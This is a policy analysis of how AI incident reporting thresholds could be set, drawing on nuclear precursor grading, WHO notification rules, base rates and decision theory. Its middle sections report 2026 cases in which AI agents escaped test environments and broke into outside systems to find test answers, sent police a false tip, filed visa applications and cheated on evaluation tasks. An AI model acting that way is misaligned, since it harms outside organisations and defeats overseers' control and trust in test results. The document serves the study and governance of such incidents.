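3. *Set tolerances.* A reportable event could be a spike above the baseline, a sustained increase over a set period, or a rate that crosses a fixed level for one type of harm or one vulnerable group.

The obvious weakness is that developers hold almost all the data. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that developers have the least incentive to report, and that without agreed tolerances each company in effect sets its own baseline. A company could inflate its baseline by taking the first measurement in a bad month, or use a detector so broad that a real increase hardly shows. If the detector flags 5,000 users per million, of whom 500 are in crisis, a doubling of real crises raises the total by only 10%.

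Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* proposes mandatory reporting, with shared definitions and probably data pooled across companies. In a summary of the work, they add that even imperfect working definitions would give regulators something to use now and refine later. These measures would make the reported figures easier to check and compare, but somebody would still have to decide how much harm is tolerable.

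A trigger based on change also ignores harm that is high but stable. In the Grok case, 53% of the images that the research group AI Forensics sampled in late December showed people in minimal attire, according to its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). An alarm based on the rate would probably have gone off within days. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January xAI, the company behind Grok, announced that it had blocked edits putting real people in revealing clothing (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026).

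By then the share had fallen below 10%, but Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images, as AI Forensics found in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). If Grok had kept making images at its earlier pace, even a 5% share would have been about 870 an hour. An alarm triggered only by increases would not go off while the rate stayed at that level.

The number of people affected can also grow while the rate stays steady. If the share of ChatGPT users showing signs of psychosis or mania had stayed at OpenAI's figure of 0.07% from October 2025 to September 2026, growth in use alone would have raised the weekly number of such users by about 280,000. A slow rise can also go unnoticed if the baseline changes every month, just as it can when developers compare each model only with the previous one.

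A fixed limit would close these gaps, and the third step allows for one. Regulators could use both an alarm for sudden increases in harm and a ceiling on its level. They could base the alarm on a company's past figures, using the control charts described earlier. The ceiling is harder to set because past figures can't show how much harm is acceptable. The Bank of England's model doesn't settle this either, since it leaves firms to set their own tolerances.

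## Events that did little harm but could have done much

Psychological harm from chatbots is hard to grade because it is spread over many people. The AI agent breakouts of 2026 were distinct events with dates and identifiable victims, but nearly all of them would score close to zero on a scale of harm done.

The best-documented breakout began as an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test, apparently without being told to. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They describe the monetary harm as limited and note that nobody was hurt.

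The table adds the year's other main cases, drawn from *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Fischer, Presta, Hoefer and Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

| Event | Known harm | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Limited monetary loss, no injuries | Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI then identified its agents |
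| An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Unauthorised access | OpenAI waited a month, then emailed a general public inbox |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test | Unauthorised access | Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked |
| Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations during testing | Unauthorised access | Anthropic disclosed it |
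| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip | A false lead for the police | Anthropic found it about two months later and told the police in early October |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications on a live government site | None processed, no systems compromised | Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October |

Fischer and Presta add that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. But the low harm is a poor measure of what the same access could have led to. Many companies run models downloaded from Hugging Face, for example, so an intruder able to tamper with those models could do far more damage than one looking for test answers.

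### How the thresholds handled them

Before California officials said that the Hugging Face hack fell below the state's reporting threshold, Arnold and Llerena had tested it against the definition that California shares with New York and Illinois. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, which left only deception. That category has three conditions:

- *The model must have deceived its developer.* The agents tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but public accounts didn't show whether they tried to hide it.
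- *It must have happened outside a test designed to elicit deception.* This was arguably true, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.
- *It must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to meet, because the hack cost little and injured nobody.

A court would probably read the third condition as they do, but they are judging the risk by the harm done. A driver who falls asleep on a motorway and wakes up unhurt on the hard shoulder has still shown how dangerous their driving is.

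Arnold and Llerena also object that a company may need a full investigation to find out whether the law's conditions for reporting hold, even though reports are meant to give the government that kind of information. When an incident is reportable, the law requires little more than a date and a short summary.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the hack, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, hold that this incident was reportable and that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta, who cite that article, think the duty remains unclear. Both views are possible because the AI Act's list of harms doesn't mention hacking. A lawyer could argue that damage to a company's servers is serious harm to property, or rely on the Commission's non-binding guidance on cybersecurity breaches. DLA Piper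 (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised the Act's definition for its vague or undefined terms.

OpenAI didn't file a formal report on a later breakout known as "RubyGems", the name of a code-sharing service, although it had formally reported an earlier one under the same law. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the lack of a report in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, adding that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

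The next step in Europe may not depend on the reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Stanciuc reports that a Commission spokesperson said in December that the Commission had only sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales. They suggested that the breakouts could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. However, the Act exempts research activities, and some legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during tests.

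If that theory succeeds, regulators could act on a harmless breakout without deciding how severe it was. They would judge the developer's precautions, much as a factory inspector can fine a company for an unguarded machine that hasn't yet injured anyone.

The US government has gone further in one respect, by demanding disclosure with no severity threshold. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the administration had no public standard for reporting incidents. On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement didn't specify penalties or how the government would enforce the demand. The statement also didn't define an incident,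 so the demand, read literally, covers every wrong answer from a chatbot.

The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. A day later, NIST, NSA and CISA published the voluntary practices that define a control incident. The definition sets a lower limit by requiring the agent's uninstructed actions to be "significant", and it excludes cases in which an attacker directed the agent. A separate category, the control near miss, covers events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Nobody is required to use these definitions, and the mandatory US demand does not include one.

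### How close a reactor came to melting

Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme to find and grade *accident precursors*, which are events or faults that could have led to damage to a reactor's core, even if they did no harm. Analysts start from what went wrong and calculate the chance that the remaining safety systems would also have failed, called the *conditional probability of core damage*. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³).

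Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. The plant has two emergency diesel generators, and either one can power the cooling system. Each has a 3% chance of failing to start. If both fail, there is a 10% chance that the crew can't restore power before the core is damaged. If the generators fail independently, the conditional probability is

0.03 × 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.00009,

or about 1 in 11,000. That makes the storm a precursor. Now suppose that one generator was in pieces for maintenance when the storm arrived. Only the other one has to fail, so the probability is

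0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003,

or 1 in 333, which makes it a significant precursor. In both versions a generator starts, the core stays cool and nobody is hurt. A scale of harm done would give both storms a zero, though the second came 33 times closer to disaster.

The calculation is sensitive to faults that affect both generators. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that contaminated fuel stops both, the probability for the first storm roughly doubles, to 0.00019.

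The NRC also grades faults that went unnoticed for a time, even if no storm occurred during that time. Suppose a broken pump raises the frequency of core damage from 1 in 100,000 a year to 6 in 100,000, and nobody notices for 73 days, a fifth of a year. The added probability of core damage is 0.00005 × 0.2 = 0.00001, which is ten times the threshold for a precursor.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the high-pressure water inside. Nothing had leaked through the lining and nobody was hurt, but the NRC put the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, six times its threshold for a significant precursor. In 2020, a windstorm cut off the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa from the grid, much like the storm in the example. The NRC's estimate for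 that event was about 0.8 in 1,000, just under the threshold.

Precursors give regulators far more data than meltdowns do. If the true frequency of meltdowns in a country tripled from once in 1,000 years to once in 333 years, nobody would notice for generations, but a rise from 5 precursors a year to 15 would be obvious within a year or two.

AI developers can't yet copy the NRC's calculation, because they have nothing like its reactor models and failure records. But its treatment of hidden faults needs less data. If a developer discovered that its monitoring of agents had been switched off for two months, the lapse would deserve a report under the same reasoning, even if no agent had misbehaved in that time.

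### Counting the safeguards that are left

A cruder method is to count the layers of protection that still worked. The lower levels of INES, the international scale for nuclear events, can be based on this alone. At level 1, a safety component has had minor problems but plenty of protection remains. At level 2, safety provisions have failed significantly without actual consequences. Level 3 includes a near accident at a power plant with no safety provisions left. An event can be rated above level 3 only if it also causes a radioactive release, serious damage inside the plant or harm to people.

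A 2006 event at Sweden's Forsmark plant released no radiation but was rated level 2, after a common-cause fault stopped part of the emergency power supply from starting. A 1989 fire at Vandellòs in Spain also released none, but it was rated level 3 because it disabled so many safety systems.

Officials also consider the worst that could have happened if the remaining layers had failed. A broken lock on a small radioactive source in a laboratory therefore can't rate as highly as a broken cooling system. An AI scale would need to account for both the failed safeguards and the worst possible harm, since an escaped agent with access only to harmless systems is less worrying than one with access to a power grid.

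By this method, the false tip to the Philadelphia police looks more serious than it would if judged by its harm alone. Nothing stopped the model from sending it, and Anthropic then took about two months to notice. The Hugging Face hack is harder to grade. The test environment failed, but Hugging Face detected the intrusion. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still needed to know, including how secure the environment had been, how OpenAI detected the breach, and how hard it was to stop. With those facts, a grader could choose between level 1 and level 3, but the state laws don't require companies to report them.

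A developer can count layers within hours, using its own logs. But the count is misleading when the layers are not independent, as at Forsmark or with two AI monitors trained on the same data.

### Diseases that WHO wants to hear about every time

Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify WHO of even one case of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS, and human flu caused by a new subtype. Health officials don't have to calculate anything first, and they must report the case within 24 hours of assessing it, whether or not the patient recovers.

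For diseases on a second list, such as cholera and yellow fever, a country must answer four questions: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO.

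Base rates largely explain why the lists differ. Smallpox has not occurred naturally since 1977, so the expected count is zero and a single case would mean something extraordinary had happened. Countries report hundreds of thousands of cholera cases in a typical year, so one more is usually of no concern outside the district.

An always-notify list for AI could include the theft of a frontier model's weights, or an agent entering an outside organisation's systems without being instructed to. Arnold and Llerena want theft and loss of control to be reportable even if no harm follows, and Gomez and colleagues' third criterion escalates similar events even if nobody is injured. A company would find such a list easier to apply than California's deception category, which requires it to judge how much an event increased catastrophic risk.

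However, a list can only contain dangers that somebody has thought of. COVID-19 wasn't on WHO's list when it appeared as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases, so it had to qualify under the question about unusual events. Similarly, a legislator listing AI incidents in 2025 would probably not have thought to include an AI filing visa applications by mistake.

### Apollo's three degrees of lost control

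Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive or escape their developers, has proposed a scale for loss of control itself. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, divide it into three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
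- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The researchers wanted to place the boundaries using scenarios that experts had already described. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of economic damage. They scored each one on a logarithmic scale,

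score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion),

so that $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion, their figure for extinction, scores 100.

Stix and colleagues based the line between deviation and bounded loss of control on a threshold from a 2011 US government assessment of threats to the country. The assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused economic losses of at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. A loss of that size scores 62. Apollo's boundary therefore has an explicit basis, which California's nearly identical figure lacks. But the same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues chose the highest of its economic thresholds, and a lower one would have been about as easy to defend.

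All the breakouts of 2026 would count as deviations. If the Hugging Face hack had cost $5 million, a made-up figure, it would score 45, and the damage would have to be 280 times greater to reach the threshold. The 12 scenarios don't help show whether the threshold is in the right place, because even the cheapest would cost $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold.

Apollo's scale is meant to measure how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. But the published scenarios had so little detail on how long it would take to regain control that the researchers used the same economic estimate for both. In practice, the score measures only money. A model that spent three weeks resisting every attempt to shut it down but broke nothing would score lower than a billing error that cost a bank $10 million. Stix and colleagues accept that money may not be the perfect measure, and they don't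 intend the boundaries to be exact.

The scale suits an emergency planner, who needs to know whether the country faces a disaster, and in July it didn't. For a safety researcher, a category that runs from a dollar to $1.4 billion is too wide to be very useful. The researcher would learn more from grouping deviations by how many safeguards failed, as the lower levels of INES do.

Official definitions differ on whether these events were losses of control. The EU's Code of Practice refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which fits an agent that attacks a company nobody told it to attack well. The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for systems with "no clear path to regaining control". By that definition, the Hugging Face hack was not a loss of control, because people could still stop the agents. The federal term "control incident"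 does not require control to be lost for any length of time, so most of the 2026 breakouts probably qualify as control incidents.

### GovAI's case for reporting near misses

The think tank GovAI argues that governments should routinely hear about harmless failures. Its September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, points out that the public learned of the recent breakouts only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that the agents had breached, and the developers. If none of them had spoken up, the reporting laws would not have made the breakouts public.

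GovAI would make near misses reportable, including those that happen during training, testing or a company's internal use of a model. Sufficiently serious cases would get an independent investigation, which the EU doesn't currently require. To make investigations possible, developers would have to preserve specified data, and investigators would need more reliable ways to trace actions to the agent that took them. Companies would then have to plan a fix, show that they had made it, and share the lessons with competitors. GovAI also wants to test "safe harbor" arrangements that encourage early and candid reports.

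The Hugging Face case supports the argument for investigations. OpenAI published a technical report and let an outside group, METR, investigate. GovAI says limited, voluntary investigations like this one produced concrete lessons, although their narrow scope left important questions open. Because the investigation was voluntary, a developer that disliked the likely findings could have refused it.

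The obvious drawback of reporting events that did little harm is that there are so many of them. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena recount. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. This is a failure of control in a loose sense, but a separate report on every such attempt would overwhelm a regulator.

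A large volume of reports can be manageable. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives about 100,000 a year from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and its staff screen them for new hazards. But those reports describe ordinary flights. AI developers deliberately create situations in which their models might misbehave, much as carmakers crash cars to test them, and some developers run enormous numbers of these tests automatically. They should not have to report every test failure as a near miss.

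A duty to report such events could also discourage testing. A developer that tests its models more thoroughly will find more failures and file more reports, which will make its rivals look safer. Arnold and Llerena worry that companies will skip risk assessments if only an assessment can trigger a duty to report. They suggest requiring a minimum standard of assessment and letting companies combine and anonymise routine reports. Many events would need only a regular summary, or a brief notice followed by a full report once the company has dealt with the problem.

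Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf". If officials hear "loss of control" applied to every model that cheats on a test, they may come to see the danger as speculative and respond slowly to a real case. This is mainly a problem for public warnings. A confidential report doesn't dull attention in the same way at an office that expects hundreds of them, provided the office can tell which ones matter.

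Safe harbour involves another trade-off, since it gives up some penalties to encourage reporting. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA's system within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI might spare a company fines for a breakout it reports honestly, while still letting victims sue. Europe's form for reporting incidents with general-purpose models offers weaker protection. According to act legal, the Commission has said only that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

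### When one report is worth reading

How much a regulator can learn from a report of misbehaviour depends on how often ordinary models misbehave in the same way. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being ten times as prone to some kind of failure as its predecessors, and the regulator hears that at least one such failure occurred during a month of testing. The table shows how much the regulator should change its 5% estimate, assuming failures are independent.

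| Failures expected in a month from an ordinary model | Chance of at least one, ordinary model | Chance of at least one, if ten times as prone | Chance that the model is ten times as prone, given the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 63% | 26% |
| 1 | 63% | Almost 100% | 8% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 5% |

In the last row, the report is worthless because every model produces one. In the first two rows, it raises the probability from 5% to between 26% and 34%, which exceeds the 25% threshold for a pause in the earlier example of a regulator weighing false alarms against misses. As a rough rule, a single failure deserves its own report if an ordinary model would cause one no more than once every ten months of testing.

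Common failures are still informative if the regulator knows how many there were. If a failure is expected 10 times a month, a model ten times as prone to it would produce about 100, far too many to attribute to chance. But the regulator would also need to know the number of tests, since 100 failures would be normal in ten times as many tests.

A developer could use this to sort its reports by how far a failure got. Suppose it runs a million agent tests a month. In 5,000 of them, the agent tries to do something outside its task, and in 50 it gets past one safeguard. About once every 20 months, an agent reaches an outside organisation. The developer could report monthly totals for the first two groups, along with the number of tests, and report each case in the third immediately. It could also use its logs to calculate a rough version of the NRC's conditional probability. In this example,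 an agent that has got past one safeguard reaches an outside organisation about 1 time in 1,000.

These numbers are invented, because no developer publishes a full set of real ones. They would also need frequent updating. An agent breaking into another organisation was a new kind of event in July 2026, but the table of the year's cases includes four such episodes from three developers, so regulators will learn less from the mere fact that another has happened. Arnold and Llerena expect some kinds of event to become less important to report once people understand them well. They recommend letting an agency adjust the list without waiting for a legislature to amend the law.

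## Should thresholds be set from base rates? The argument and a worked example

California's legislature gave no reason for choosing 50 people and $1 billion. Nuclear and aviation regulators started from a background risk or an accident record, and legislatures could do the same for AI. The argument for setting thresholds this way has four steps:

1. A threshold should pick out events that ordinary institutions, such as hospitals, insurers and courts, do not already absorb.
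2. Researchers can measure how often ordinary causes produce harm of each size.
3. The line therefore belongs at a size that ordinary causes rarely reach.
4. A departure from the usual rate should count too, even if no single event is large.

The argument for setting thresholds from base rates works better for emergency aid than for reporting. Thresholds set this way are far too high unless the law also has a test of causation.

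### What ordinary institutions absorb

The international disaster database EM-DAT already uses a criterion of this kind, defining a disaster as an event that "overwhelms local capacity" and requires a request for outside help, according to Our World in Data's *Global number of reported natural disasters by the number of deaths* (2026). Insurers make a similar distinction. *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (Leiserson, 2025) explains that cyber insurers have become more confident about pricing everyday losses, such as an email scam at one company, but still struggle to model an incident that hits many customers at once.

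The size of a loss is a poor guide to whether institutions can absorb it. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. In *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover no more than 10% to 20% of this. Cohn (2024) reported in *Fortune 500 Firms To See $5.4 Billion In CrowdStrike Losses* that the ratings agency Fitch thought insurers would probably avoid any major financial impact.

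In late August 2025, hackers attacked the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover and stopped its production for weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations (Computer Weekly, *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*). Business Today's *Jaguar Land Rover hack triggers £1.9 billion economic loss* (2025) converts this to $2.55 billion, less than half the CrowdStrike figure. Yet the British government had to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan to help the company recover.

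The Centre grades incidents from 1 to 5 by cost and how many people they affect. It put both of these incidents in category 3, which covers losses of £1 billion to £5 billion, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025). A minister could not have told from the category that one of them would lead to a government loan guarantee.

A loss can also be called "absorbed" when the victims paid for it. Insurers came through the CrowdStrike outage largely because their customers bore most of the loss. Damage that a rich country can absorb may also be catastrophic in a poorer one, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

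Lawmakers could drop the numerical threshold and test response capacity directly, but the United States has tried this without much success. Congress set up a fund for major cyber incidents, and to use it officials must assess whether "otherwise available resources" could deal with one. Leiserson says the government has never used the money, partly because the criteria are so hard to assess.

The capacity to cope with an incident is the wrong test for whether to report it. A hospital may cope easily with one patient who gets the wrong dose from AI software, but a thousand other hospitals could be running the same software.

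### How often ordinary events pass 50 deaths or $1 billion

Base rates for natural disasters are easy to find. EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* lists 358 disasters in 2025, with 16,607 deaths and $169.7 billion in damage. Mongabay's *Disaster impacts in 2025 were typical despite no mega disasters* (2026) describes the year as typical. The disasters killed an average of 46 people each, just under California's threshold, but a few, including earthquakes in Myanmar and Afghanistan, dominate the death toll.

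Yearly death totals make a poor baseline for the same reason. *2024 Disasters in Numbers* (2025), from CRED, the research centre that runs EM-DAT, gives 16,753 deaths for 2024. That is about a quarter of the average for 2004 to 2023, mainly because 2024 had no mass disaster.

It is better to count events above a fixed size. Sustainability by Numbers' *How many people died in disasters in 2024?* mentions about 15 floods, storms, landslides and wildfires that each killed more than 100 people. If death tolls follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1, twice as many disasters, or about 30 a year, killed more than 50.

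Losses above $1 billion are common too. Climate Central counted 23 weather disasters of that size in the United States alone in 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre has also warned that a single cloud outage could cost the UK up to £1.7 billion, according to Insurance Day's *UK cloud service outage event loss could reach £1.7bn*.

Ordinary causes therefore exceed both of California's thresholds dozens of times a year. Under the same power law, a natural disaster kills more than 1,500 people about once a year. A legislature that wanted ordinary causes to cross its threshold only once a year would have to set it at about 1,500 deaths, and an AI system could then kill 1,400 people without crossing it.

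The argument goes wrong here because it compares AI with the wrong events. Nobody will report an earthquake as an AI incident, so earthquake deaths have no bearing on false alarms. False alarms come from ordinary misfortunes in which somebody happened to be using AI. A test of causation can exclude most of these without raising the threshold, which is how the EU can set its threshold at one death.

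The two computer failures also suggest that California's $1 billion threshold is harder to reach than it seems. The act counts damage to or loss of property, but much of the cost in both cases came from grounded planes, idle assembly lines and other lost business. Even if an AI had caused the failures, a court might find that neither did $1 billion of property damage.

### Involvement, contribution and cause

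Suppose ten cyberattacks a year each do more than $1 billion of damage. The attackers use a chatbot in nine of them, mostly to translate emails or tidy up code, and in three of those nine a model does a substantial share of the work. A rule that counts any AI involvement would count nine attacks a year, while one that requires a material contribution would count three. As more people use chatbots for everything, the involvement rule will eventually count all ten, even if AI makes no attack worse.

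The gap is much wider for common harms. A rule covering all 108,000 suicides expected each year among ChatGPT's users would fire nearly 300 times a day. If chatbots raised the suicide rate by 1%, a rule limited to the deaths they caused would fire about three times a day, assuming anyone could identify those deaths.

Lawyers often ask whether harm would have occurred *but for* a particular cause. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung treat this test as the minimum an AI threshold should require, but warn that alone it would cover a very large number of marginal cases. If a chatbot recommends a train that crashes and kills a passenger, the passenger would have lived but for the recommendation. SB 53's "materially contribute" standard should exclude that case, because the recommendation did not make a crash more likely.

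The but-for test can also exclude incidents that should count. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a spying campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work for a Chinese state-sponsored group. With more staff, the group might have managed the same break-ins without AI, so the test could exclude the campaign even though the AI's contribution was plainly material.

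Meta's test is stricter still. Its policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves the "critical" level for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's threat scenarios. Under that wording, a model might not qualify if a rival's model could enable the same scenario.

"Material contribution" seems the best of these tests for reporting, but it leaves a lot to interpretation. Jackson and colleagues list "material" among the vague qualifiers that make company thresholds hard to enforce. If a law combines an exact number with this word, people will argue more about the word than about the number.

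### When there is no base rate

Some new harms, such as an AI agent breaking into another company, have an expected count of zero without AI. Others, such as a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help, have an unknown base rate. Koessler and colleagues consider the lack of reliable estimates the main limitation of *risk thresholds*, which set a maximum likelihood for a given amount of harm. Past incidents provide little data, and the available information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence on who might misuse them.

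Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues reply in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) that assessors can still estimate in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Suppose they judge that a disaster has a yearly chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and would kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people. Expected deaths then lie between 1 and 100 a year. That is precise enough to rank the risk above one with 0.01 expected deaths a year. But the estimate can't show whether the risk would meet the HSE limit for an accident with 50 or more deaths, because that limit, 1 in 5,000 a year, falls inside the likelihood band.

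Koessler and colleagues reach a compromise that fits this example. They distinguish risk thresholds from *capability thresholds*, which concern what a model can do, and *compute thresholds*, which concern how much computation went into training it. Compute is the easiest to measure but the furthest from harm, so they would use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look. For the others, they recommend that a company:

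1. decide how much risk is acceptable
2. map the ways a model could cause harm
3. work out which capabilities would push the risk past the limit
4. rely mainly on those capability thresholds when making decisions.

Estimates of risk should "inform, but not determine" the decision until they become more reliable.

Companies have been slow to take the first step. Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that they were still using capability thresholds instead of stating likelihood and severity directly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that a phrase like "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern about biological weapons but is not precise enough to enforce consistently.

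Jackson and colleagues found a few numbers in company frameworks. The AI company Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold fall in an attacker's costs. In an early framework, OpenAI proposed a threshold of doubling an operator's productivity, but later dropped it. xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far closer to California's figures than to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. None of these includes a probability. Jackson and colleagues would add probabilities with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked variables. New evidence about one variable, such as how persuasive a model's scam emails are, updates the estimates for the rest.

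### A rate people accept can still be wrong

Base rates measure how much harm people put up with, which may be far too much. If driverless cars killed exactly as many people as human drivers do, they would never exceed a threshold set at the human rate. Raman and colleagues warn that "Status quo risks cannot be the aspiration", and that an existing danger doesn't excuse a similar one from AI. They also object to a baseline that rises with each new model. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that if companies include the models they expect from competitors in their baselines, each can justify being reckless by assuming that the others will be.

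Accepted rates also vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million, a British figure for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, a Swiss figure for fixed installations and tunnels. An AI regulator who copied another industry's limit could choose between figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

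These objections rule out using a base rate to define how much harm is acceptable, but they have much less force against using one to predict how often an alarm will sound. To interpret a report of 110 cases, a regulator needs to know that 100 would have occurred anyway, even if it considers all 100 unacceptable.

Someone still has to decide what is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy to do this than companies, whose products impose risks on everybody else. They also recommend stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Some risks may call for a ban rather than an acceptable rate. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a session in which 76 experts discussed what such "red lines" might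 cover and how governments could enforce them.

### Intent, certainty and gaming

Courts treat a murder as worse than a fatal accident, although one person dies in each. Part of the reason is that a murderer may kill again, and a hacker or an AI agent that has got out of control may also cause more harm. Scales of damage miss this risk, and they miss other things too. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks*, the Centre gave almost its lowest rating to a 2023 attack on MoveIT, a file transfer service, which exposed the personal data of about 64 million people. The rating was reasonable for a scale of economic cost, but the victims might consider the attack more severe.

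Raising or lowering the death-toll threshold can't fix this, so a law needs a separate test for conduct, which should apply well before the conduct becomes dangerous. For example, Raman and colleagues would set the threshold for self-copying several levels below the point where a model can copy itself.

Fixed thresholds give companies certainty, because they can check a count against a number such as 50 without hiring a statistician. Raman and colleagues also think that different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict. Using base rates needn't make this harder, because the regulator can do the statistics. If 4 cases a month are normal, it could publish a rule that companies must report any month with more than 10, and revise the figure each year.

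Companies could also game the threshold by dividing up the harm. If each product has its own limit on risk, a developer with ten products is allowed ten times as much risk. American regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, so the permitted total stayed about the same. An AI regulator could likewise set one limit for everything a company releases, and add up incidents that have the same cause.

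Stopping companies from skewing their estimates is harder. One remedy from Koessler and colleagues is to have a different assessor estimate the probability of each step, such as each of the five steps from thinking of a biological weapon to releasing it. This makes it harder to aim for a desired answer, but small biases multiply. If each assessor's estimate is 20% too low, the combined probability is about a third (0.8⁵) of what it should be.

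### Weighing false alarms against misses

If departures from the baseline matter, someone must decide how large a departure justifies action. Under the earlier rule, an official acts when the probability of danger is above *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* is the loss from a miss. This is the same as acting when the odds of danger are above *F* / *M*.

Evidence changes the odds through the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the danger is real divided by the probability of seeing it if not. Multiplying the odds of danger before the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards. The official should therefore raise the alarm when

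likelihood ratio > prior odds against danger × *F* / *M*.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new model has a serious fault, so the prior odds against a fault are 49 to 1. A sound model produces an average of 4 complaints a month and a faulty one produces 8. If the complaints are independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of a fault after *k* complaints in a month is 2^*k* × e^(−4).

With the earlier values for a report (1 if needless, 99 if missed), the company should report when the ratio is above 49 × 1/99, or about 0.5. With the values for a pause (100 if needless, 300 if missed), it should pause when the ratio is above 49 × 100/300, or about 16.

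| Complaints in a month | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fault | Report? | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6% | No | No |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.2% | Yes | No |
| 8 | 4.7 | 9% | Yes | No |
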